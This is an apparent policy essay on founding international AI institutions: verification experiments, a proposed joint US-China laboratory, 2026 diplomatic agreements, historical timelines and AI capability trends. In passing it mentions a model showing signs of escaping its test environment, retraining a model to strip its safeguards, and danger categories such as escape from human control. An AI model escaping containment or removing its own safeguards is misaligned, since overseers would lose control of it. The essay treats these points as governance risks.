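American and Chinese scientists could try something similar with AI. Each country would train a harmless model of an agreed size in one of its own data centres, while visitors estimated the amount of computing from the building's power use and network traffic. They would write down their estimate before the host revealed the true figure. A run of 10²³ operations would take 1,000 H100 chips a little over a day. The visitors wouldn't need to see the model's weights or training code, and both governments would learn how far to trust measurements they might later need for a treaty.

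The comparison is limited because a secret training run is much harder to detect than a large nuclear test. Seismometers around the world can detect an underground explosion of 150 kilotons, so neither country could hide one. A successful experiment at a declared data centre would also provide no information about undeclared ones.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay at home

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, tens of thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were left with little or no pay. Western governments worried that Iran, Libya or North Korea would hire them. In February 1992 the United States, Germany and Russia proposed an International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research.

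| Date | Event | Months since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | The three governments propose the centre | 0 |
| November 1992 | The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia sign the agreement | 9 |
| December 1993 | They sign a protocol to apply it provisionally | 22 |
| March 1994 | The centre starts work and approves its first projects | 25 |

Russia's parliament caused most of the delay by not ratifying the agreement. The founders used a protocol of December 1993 to open the centre without ratification. Russia never ratified the agreement, so the centre worked in Moscow for about twenty years under an arrangement meant to be temporary. CERN's founders had also used an interim agreement to start early, but here the interim agreement took the place of the permanent one.

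The Americans and Europeans each pledged about $25 million at the start, and Japan pledged $17 million. By about 2010 the centre had committed more than $800 million to over 2,500 projects, some of it from companies and other partners. It was a grant office rather than a laboratory. Scientists proposed projects, for example on vaccines or nuclear waste, and did the work at their own institutes. The centre paid them individually and tax-free, which made it harder for their managers to take the money. Russia didn't have to let foreigners into its weapons programmes, though the funders could audit the projects they paid for.

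The evidence that the centre worked is encouraging but not very strong. In a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But people may not do what they tell an interviewer, and scientists who win grants may have better prospects at home even without the grants.

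Nobody knows how many scientists would have left without the money. At least one former Soviet weapons specialist worked in Iran in the 1990s. IAEA inspectors later suspected that his knowledge of explosives had helped Iran's nuclear programme, but he denied it. The grants usually paid for only part of a scientist's year, so a scientist could do civilian research for the centre and still work on weapons for the rest of the year.

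In 2010 President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the centre. The arrangement had depended on Russia needing the money, and by then the country was much richer and no longer did. Officials said the centre had done its job. The Moscow office closed in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan, where it still works with other countries.

China doesn't need Western money to pay its AI researchers, so governments would have to offer them something else, such as computing time, respected colleagues or early access to results. A joint fund could still work as the centre did. American and Chinese researchers would stay at their own universities, study public models and publish what they found, without either country sharing its secrets.

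### The case for a joint American-Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments together create the best AI laboratory in the world.

One argument for including rival states is that a race to build very powerful AI is dangerous. If one country is about to gain permanent military dominance, its rival has a reason to attack before that happens. Both would be safer if they obtained very powerful AI at the same time.

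Goldstein and Salib don't think disarmament will work, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and a great deal of wealth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. Sharing AI means giving up less, because software can be copied at almost no cost and the leader keeps its own copy. But the countries would struggle to trust each other, since either could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They argue that if a joint laboratory always had the best model, neither country would need to worry about what the other was hiding.

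They imagine merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, into a laboratory they call "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model would still be far behind.

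Goldstein and Salib think the laboratory would be safer than two competing ones because its managers would have no rival to hurry them. But it would mainly build AI, and as with the MAGIC consortium, most of the safety benefit comes from ending the race.

### Theft, control and travel

The usual objection to working with China is that it would steal the technology. Goldstein and Salib answer that both countries are supposed to get the technology, so leaks between them are useful. Their argument doesn't address theft by anyone else. Both countries would hold the model, and thieves could target whichever guarded it less well. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks companies may need government help to defend against determined states. In a joint project, that help would have to come from American and Chinese security agencies, which normally spy on each other.

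A more serious problem is that a joint laboratory can't stay ahead of a country that is entitled to copy everything the laboratory makes. Suppose the joint laboratory's newest model scores 100 on some scale. China takes its copy and improves it in secret for six months, until it scores 110. The United States, fearing this, does the same. Each national laboratory then has everything the joint one has, plus its own discoveries.

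The joint laboratory could remain the best only if both countries shut down their secret projects or left them without enough chips and researchers. Each would then have to check that the other had done so, which requires the kind of inspection the proposal was meant to avoid. The full plan therefore seems nearly unworkable, at least until inspectors can reliably find hidden training runs. The laboratory would still narrow the gap between the two countries, which might have some value.

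Sharing control of the laboratory is just as hard. With two equal members, every serious disagreement is a deadlock. If a model shows signs of escaping its test environment, one government may want to stop and the other to continue. The founders could agree that a deadlock automatically pauses the work, but then a country with a strong secret project could vote to pause whenever its own scientists needed time to catch up. A third country could host the building so that neither member could seize it, but both would need to trust the host with extremely valuable computers. The laboratory also couldn't control what each country did with its own version of a model, since anyone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards.

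Staff might also be unable to travel to work. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The American directive of June 2026 shut out even foreigners from friendly countries, and a Chinese citizen would have almost no chance of getting an American security clearance. The Moscow centre avoided this problem because its scientists worked in their own countries, but if a merged OpenAI and DeepSeek did the same, it would lose the daily contact that Goldstein and Salib value.

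American chip policy is also moving away from equal shares. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, three days later.

### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

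By 5 December 2026 the two governments had announced several forms of cooperation on AI. None of them is a joint laboratory.

| Date | Announcement | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| May | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Its subjects and participants |
| 25–26 September | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and a dialogue due to meet by November | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
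| 20 November | People should be involved in all major military decisions that use AI | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Their content, timing and application |

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, following Trump's visit to Beijing, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, Xinhua, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the 2026 talks the countries' first AI dialogue.

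Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House announced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents were serious enough for the channel. The Chinese government confirmed in a short statement the plan for a channel and a November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

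On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods as well as setting up the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods is the most relevant promise for a research institution, because if the two countries tested models in the same way, each could at least understand the other's results. Neither government seems to have published any shared methods since then.

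Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

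Trump announced the guardrails at the White House on 20 November, saying that superintelligence "may be too super". He had previously opposed AI regulation because he thought it would help China, so this was a real change. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Progress on a similar military agreement suggests that the details could take time. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on communicating during military crises. In November officials were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, and disagreements within the American administration were slowing the work, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two countries' armed forces have discussed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air for decades, but their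 officials have only begun to discuss what an AI incident is.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The two leaders could agree on which incidents each country must report and how quickly. For example, they could require a report within 24 hours whenever an AI system breaks into computers in the other country, even if nobody intended it. Neither side would have to reveal a model's weights, and engineers who received the warning could start disconnecting hospitals and power grids from the affected networks.

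## Estimating how long it will take

The five governments worried about one dangerous model will want to know how soon a joint laboratory could produce useful results. Past projects took from one month to several decades to produce a first result. The table counts calendar months from the first official proposal, so a figure can be off by a month.

| Case and date of proposal | Decision | Signature | First staff | First result | Entry into force | Full operation |
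|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspections in Iraq, April 1991 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Network of AI safety institutes, May 2024 | 0 | – | – | 6 | – | – |
| Joint Verification Experiment, November 1987 | 6 | 6 | – | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| British AI Safety Institute, March 2023 | 1 | – | 3 | 14 | – | 13 (a minister's claim) |
| Moscow science centre, February 1992 | 9 | 9 | 25 | 25 | Never (provisional: 25) | – |
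| Intelsat, May 1961 | 15 | 39 | – | 47 | 141 (interim: 39) | About 98 |
| Manhattan Project, October 1939 | 38 | 46 | About 42 | 69 | 46 | 70 |
| IAEA, December 1953 | 34 | 34 | – | 73–108 | 43 | 195 |
| CERN, December 1949 | 26 | 26 | 29 | 92 | 57 (interim: 29) | 119 |
| Chemical weapons inspectors, before 1983 | Over 120 | Over 120 | Over 120 | Over 173 | Over 171 | – |
| ITER, November 1985 | 235 | 252 | About 30 | About 580 (planned) | 263 | About 640 (planned) |

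A dash means the milestone doesn't apply or has no clear date. Where nobody recorded an earlier commitment, the signature counts as the decision. The first result is whatever the founders wanted first, such as an inspection, a satellite in orbit or a working accelerator. For the Manhattan Project, the first staff are those at Los Alamos, and the signature is the Quebec Agreement's, with Britain.

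The British row shows how loosely people use "full operation". A minister called the institute fully functioning a month before it published its first test results.

### How the choice of clock changes the ranking

Intelsat produced its first result in 47 months, about half the 92 months CERN needed. But CERN had a permanent treaty after 57 months, while Intelsat took 141. The Moscow centre was the fifth fastest to produce a first result, but it ranks last on time to a permanent treaty because it never got one.

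Counting from the decision changes the order again. The chemical weapons inspectors then reached a first result sooner than CERN, in 53 months against 66, because this count leaves out more than ten years of negotiation. The Manhattan Project took about as long as Intelsat on this count, 31 months against 32, rather than much longer.

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. CERN's *1954* describes Louis de Broglie's message of December 1949 as the first official proposal, although he was a physicist, not a minister. CERN's treaty took 51 months if we count from the UNESCO resolution of June 1950 instead. For Intelsat, MacAskill and Hadshar trace the idea of a government-led system to a staff report for Lyndon Johnson in autumn 1960. Starting there would add about half a year to every figure in that row.

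These precedents can support a claim that a laboratory could be set up quickly or that it would come too late, depending on the start and end dates chosen. For the five governments, the most useful measure is the time from the proposal to the first result, because they learn nothing about the model from a treaty taking effect.

### Four explanations of speed

An emergency seems to speed up the steps that leaders can order themselves, but to do much less for steps that need a parliament's vote. Inspectors reached Iraq within weeks, and the Manhattan Project built whole towns and a bomb within 31 months of committing to full-scale plants. But the Americans took 38 months from the first meeting of Roosevelt's uranium committee to make that commitment, even though the war in Europe had already begun by then. Fear of what unemployed weapons scientists might do led the Moscow centre's founders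 to sign within nine months, but Russia's parliament then delayed them for more than a year.

Having few members only partly explains why some groups move quickly. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions, and the ten-member network of institutes each produced a result within nine months. Yet the same two governments took more than sixteen years to bring the underlying treaty into force. Having few members probably did speed up the Intelsat talks, because the members had to divide up costs and votes. The network's members had no costs or votes to divide, so ten of them could move as fast as two.

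Interim agreements helped institutions start sooner. CERN's took effect 28 months before its permanent convention, and Intelsat's 102 months before. Kowarski explains that governments ratified CERN's interim agreement in under three months because it required so little money. His account also shows that planners can underestimate how long it takes to ratify a permanent convention. CERN's scientific advisers expected the provisional stage to take 12 to 18 months. The staff finished their plans in about 14, but governments then took another 15 to ratify the convention. The interim agreement let engineers start early, but CERN's first accelerator still came more than five years later.

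Of the possible explanations, the reuse of existing staff and buildings fits the table best. The five fastest cases relied mainly on people and places that governments already had, while the other six had to build, buy or recruit most of what they needed. However, the fast projects also chose smaller jobs, and testing a chatbot takes less time than building a reactor whether or not a project reuses staff and buildings.

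CERN offers a partial check on this, because it used both existing laboratories and a new site under the same agreement. Its theorists started in 1952 at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, and other trainees went to laboratories in Liverpool and Uppsala. Its experimenters had to wait until 1957 for a new site and a new machine. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because theorists don't need an accelerator, but many researchers at an AI laboratory can similarly work on public models before a guarded room is built.

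Reusing an existing institute has a political drawback. Some of CERN's experts wanted to build the whole laboratory around a national centre such as Copenhagen. According to Kowarski, the members preferred a new site partly to show that the effort was truly multinational. The five governments would face the same choice if one of them offered its own institute as the host.

### What eleven cases can't show

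Eleven cases are too few to tell four explanations apart. If each explanation is present or absent, there are sixteen combinations, so at least five have no case. Founders also learn from one another, so the cases aren't independent.

A bigger problem is that nearly all these projects got started. The table omits the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and the many proposals that no government took up, because they have no founding time. The organisation meant to enforce the 1996 nuclear test ban is still provisional after thirty years.

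Suppose governments propose twenty institutions, of which eight open after an average of 40 months and the rest never open. A historian who studies only the eight will report that such institutions take 40 months to open, although most of the proposals failed. The table is therefore evidence about how long founding takes when it succeeds, but very weak evidence about whether a particular proposal will succeed. A government that needs an answer should have another way of getting one.

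### A schedule for the five countries

The next table is a rough plan for a secure laboratory with five friendly members, including the developer's home country. Durations are in months. "S" marks a figure taken from a precedent, and "A" marks an assumption.

| Step | Can start after | Low | Middle | High | Finished by (middle case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | The proposal | 1 S | 9 A | 15 S | Month 9 |
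| Interim agreement in force | Political decision | 6 S | 12 A | 25 S | Month 21 |
| Host site | Political decision | 2 A | 5 S | 48 S | Month 14 |
| Clearances | Political decision | 6 A | 12 A | 24 A | Month 21 |
| Protected computing | Host site | 6 A | 18 A | 36 A | Month 32 |
| Model access | Interim agreement | 1 S | 9 S | 18 A | Month 30 |
| First result | All of the above | 1 S | 3 S | 12 A | Month 35 |
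| Permanent treaty | Interim agreement | 28 S | 48 A | 102 S | Month 69 |

British ministers funded their taskforce a month after announcing it, but they had no partners to persuade. The high figure for the decision comes from Intelsat and runs from Kennedy's announcement to the Act of Congress. The low figure for the interim agreement also comes from Intelsat, whose agreement took effect six months after the negotiators' first exploratory meeting. The 25 months come from the Moscow centre and run from proposal to provisional start. That covers more than this step, so the figure is a little too pessimistic. The middle figure is longer than Intelsat's six months because the five governments would have to agree on secrecy as well as money.

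The middle estimate for choosing a site comes from CERN. According to CERN's *Early beginnings*, the council invited bids in May 1952, asked for them by the end of July, and chose Geneva in October. ITER's members took about four years to choose a site after their engineers had finished the design.

AI companies met Britain's prime minister in 2023, and within a month they had promised Britain access. The American institute signed its first testing agreements nine months after it was created. The figures for the permanent treaty are the time between the interim and permanent agreements at CERN and Intelsat.

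In one recent case, it took twelve weeks to get from model access to a published result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how far AI was speeding up research there, and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The team had four people, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A standard test can be much quicker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a minimum of one to two weeks for running its main evaluation.

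All the figures for clearances and protected computing are assumptions. Founders should replace them with estimates from their own vetting agencies and suppliers as early as possible, because in the middle case the computing figure affects the total more than any other.

### The longest chain

After the political decision, the governments can negotiate the agreement, choose the site and vet staff at the same time. They can negotiate the permanent treaty while the laboratory is working. So the date of the first result depends on the longest sequence of steps that must be done one after another.

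In all three cases this chain runs from the decision through the site and the computing to the first result. It takes 1 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 10 months in the low case, 9 + 5 + 18 + 3 = 35 in the middle case and 15 + 48 + 36 + 12 = 111 in the high case.

The low total is how long the chain takes if every step goes very well, and the high total is how long it takes if every step goes very badly. If four steps each had an independent one-in-ten chance of taking their high duration, the chance that all four would do so is one in 10,000. The high total is more likely than that because delays tend to come together, since a quarrel between two governments can hold up the site, the budget and the computers at once.

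In the middle case, a second chain of steps takes almost as long. The decision, interim agreement, model access and first result add up to 33 months. If the founders fit out a guarded room at the developer's data centre instead of building anything, the time needed for the site falls to two months and for the computing to six. This saves only two months overall, because the room then stands empty while lawyers negotiate access to the model.

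They save much more time if they also negotiate access alongside the interim agreement and sign both on the same day. The agreement, access and clearances are then ready by month 21, and the first result comes in month 24. Either change alone saves two months or less, but both together save eleven. Before ministers pay extra for faster construction, they should check that the diplomats will finish early enough for the site to be used sooner.

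### Sixteen doublings

A schedule of 24 or 35 months would be fast by historical standards, but AI may change a great deal in the meantime. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually works much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

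CERN took 57 months from proposal to entry into force. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 15.8 times in that period, growing by a factor of roughly 58,000.

| Schedule | Months | Doublings | 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country laboratory, low | 10 | 2.8 | About 185 hours, or over a month of one person's work |
| Five-country laboratory, middle | 35 | 9.7 | About 11 years of one person's work |
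| CERN, to entry into force | 57 | 15.8 | Almost 800 years of one person's work |

(A year of work here is 2,000 hours.)

The bottom row shouldn't be read as a forecast, because testing a model on an 800-year task would require timing a person doing it, which is impossible. Even much shorter tasks are hard to time. METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured people's times on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. The calculation does show that founders who spend 57 months on a treaty will have planned their laboratory around models that nobody uses any more.

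The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time, because any error in it compounds over the 57 months. METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. At that rate, 57 months would contain only about eight doublings, and the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 280 instead of 58,000.

### Why the trend may not hold

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a computer can check. METR points out that the people it times know less about a task's background than an employee would, and so take longer.

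OpenAI's researchers give AI agents messier tasks, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of very roughly two hours on this kind of work, far below 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes long at Google. Naam calculates that projections from benchmark scores were more than thirty times too high.

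Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark as a measure of all work, but his figures concern how capable agents are more than whether they are improving. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the two groups of tasks were otherwise similar, the time horizon on real research more than doubled in seven months. At one doubling every seven months, it would still double five times over the middle schedule of 35 months, a 32-fold increase.

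AI is improving more slowly at tasks that require judgement, which matters more to a safety laboratory than to a software company. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inventing evaluations would be much of the work of the five governments' researchers. AI can probably shorten the schedule by writing the laboratory's software, but the governments would still have to ratify any treaty themselves.

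The trend could also get faster. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. On her extrapolation, even the ten-month schedule would barely be fast enough.

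Outsiders can't determine how strong the evidence is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

Founders can plan sensibly without knowing the right doubling time. They can write the mandate around kinds of danger, such as hacking or escape from human control, rather than the names and sizes of particular models. They can reserve electricity and floor space early and choose the chips as late as the supplier allows. They can also ask the national institutes to study the model that worries them now, since even on the low schedule the new institution would take ten months to give an answer.

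### Preparing before there is an agreement

Belfield expects international AI institutions to take years or even decades to build, but thinks they can grow in phases out of what already exists. Much of the first phase needs no treaty.

The five governments can start with a standard questionnaire for possible hosts. CERN's planners sent the same questions to the authorities at all four candidate sites and compared the answers before the council chose. An AI version would ask about electricity, visas, legal immunity and how quickly the host's police could enter the building. Officials can do this in a few weeks. With the answers in hand, ministers might choose a site on the day they take the political decision, which would save two of the middle schedule's 35 months. (Beyond that point, the negotiations over access become the longest chain.)

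A small team can also write the first budget. CERN's budget estimate for its first seven years rose from 120 million Swiss francs in October 1952 to 130 million the following March. An 8% increase is easy to explain to a finance minister, especially before anyone has signed.

Lawyers can draft the access contract with a developer, including a list of measurements researchers may take, and each government can start vetting its own candidates. If the five governments later fail to agree, they will still have the draft contract and a group of cleared researchers. CERN's advisers used the same inducement in 1951, when they proposed giving every member free use of all plans and drawings.

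Long contracts for chips should wait, because the chips may be out of date before the building is ready. The transfer of any model weights should also wait.

### Signs that the schedule is slipping

In the middle schedule, clearances finish eleven months before the computers are ready, so vetting could take that much longer without delaying the first result. The interim agreement and model access together have only two months to spare. The choice of host site has no slack, so each month the governments take beyond month 14 delays the first result by a month.

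Founders can update the forecast by scaling it to their pace so far. If nine months of planned work took twelve, and the rest goes equally slowly, the first result will come after 35 × 12/9, or about 47 months. Founders should repeat this calculation every quarter and publish the result, since officials will otherwise be tempted to assume that the lost time can be made up later.

Another early warning sign is a government that has signed the agreement but hasn't set a date for parliament to vote on it. The vote may never happen, as the Moscow centre's founders discovered. CERN's convention didn't require all twelve members to ratify it before it took effect, so CERN came into being while three still hadn't. The five governments should likewise let their agreement take effect before the slowest parliament has ratified it, as long as the developer's home country has.

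Opening and publication dates don't show every delay. A laboratory can open on time with only last year's model to study, or publish on time after the developer has removed most of the evidence. Companies still decide whether outside evaluators get access, as Mother Jones points out. If the draft contract lets the developer remove anything it considers confidential without independent review, the founders should count the first result as late even if a report appears on schedule.

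The founders should also agree at the start on a date for giving up on the full plan. They could decide, for example, that if they have no site by month 18, they will use a guarded room at the developer's data centre and let the national institutes do everything else. They will find this much easier to agree on before any of the five has spent two years campaigning to be the host.
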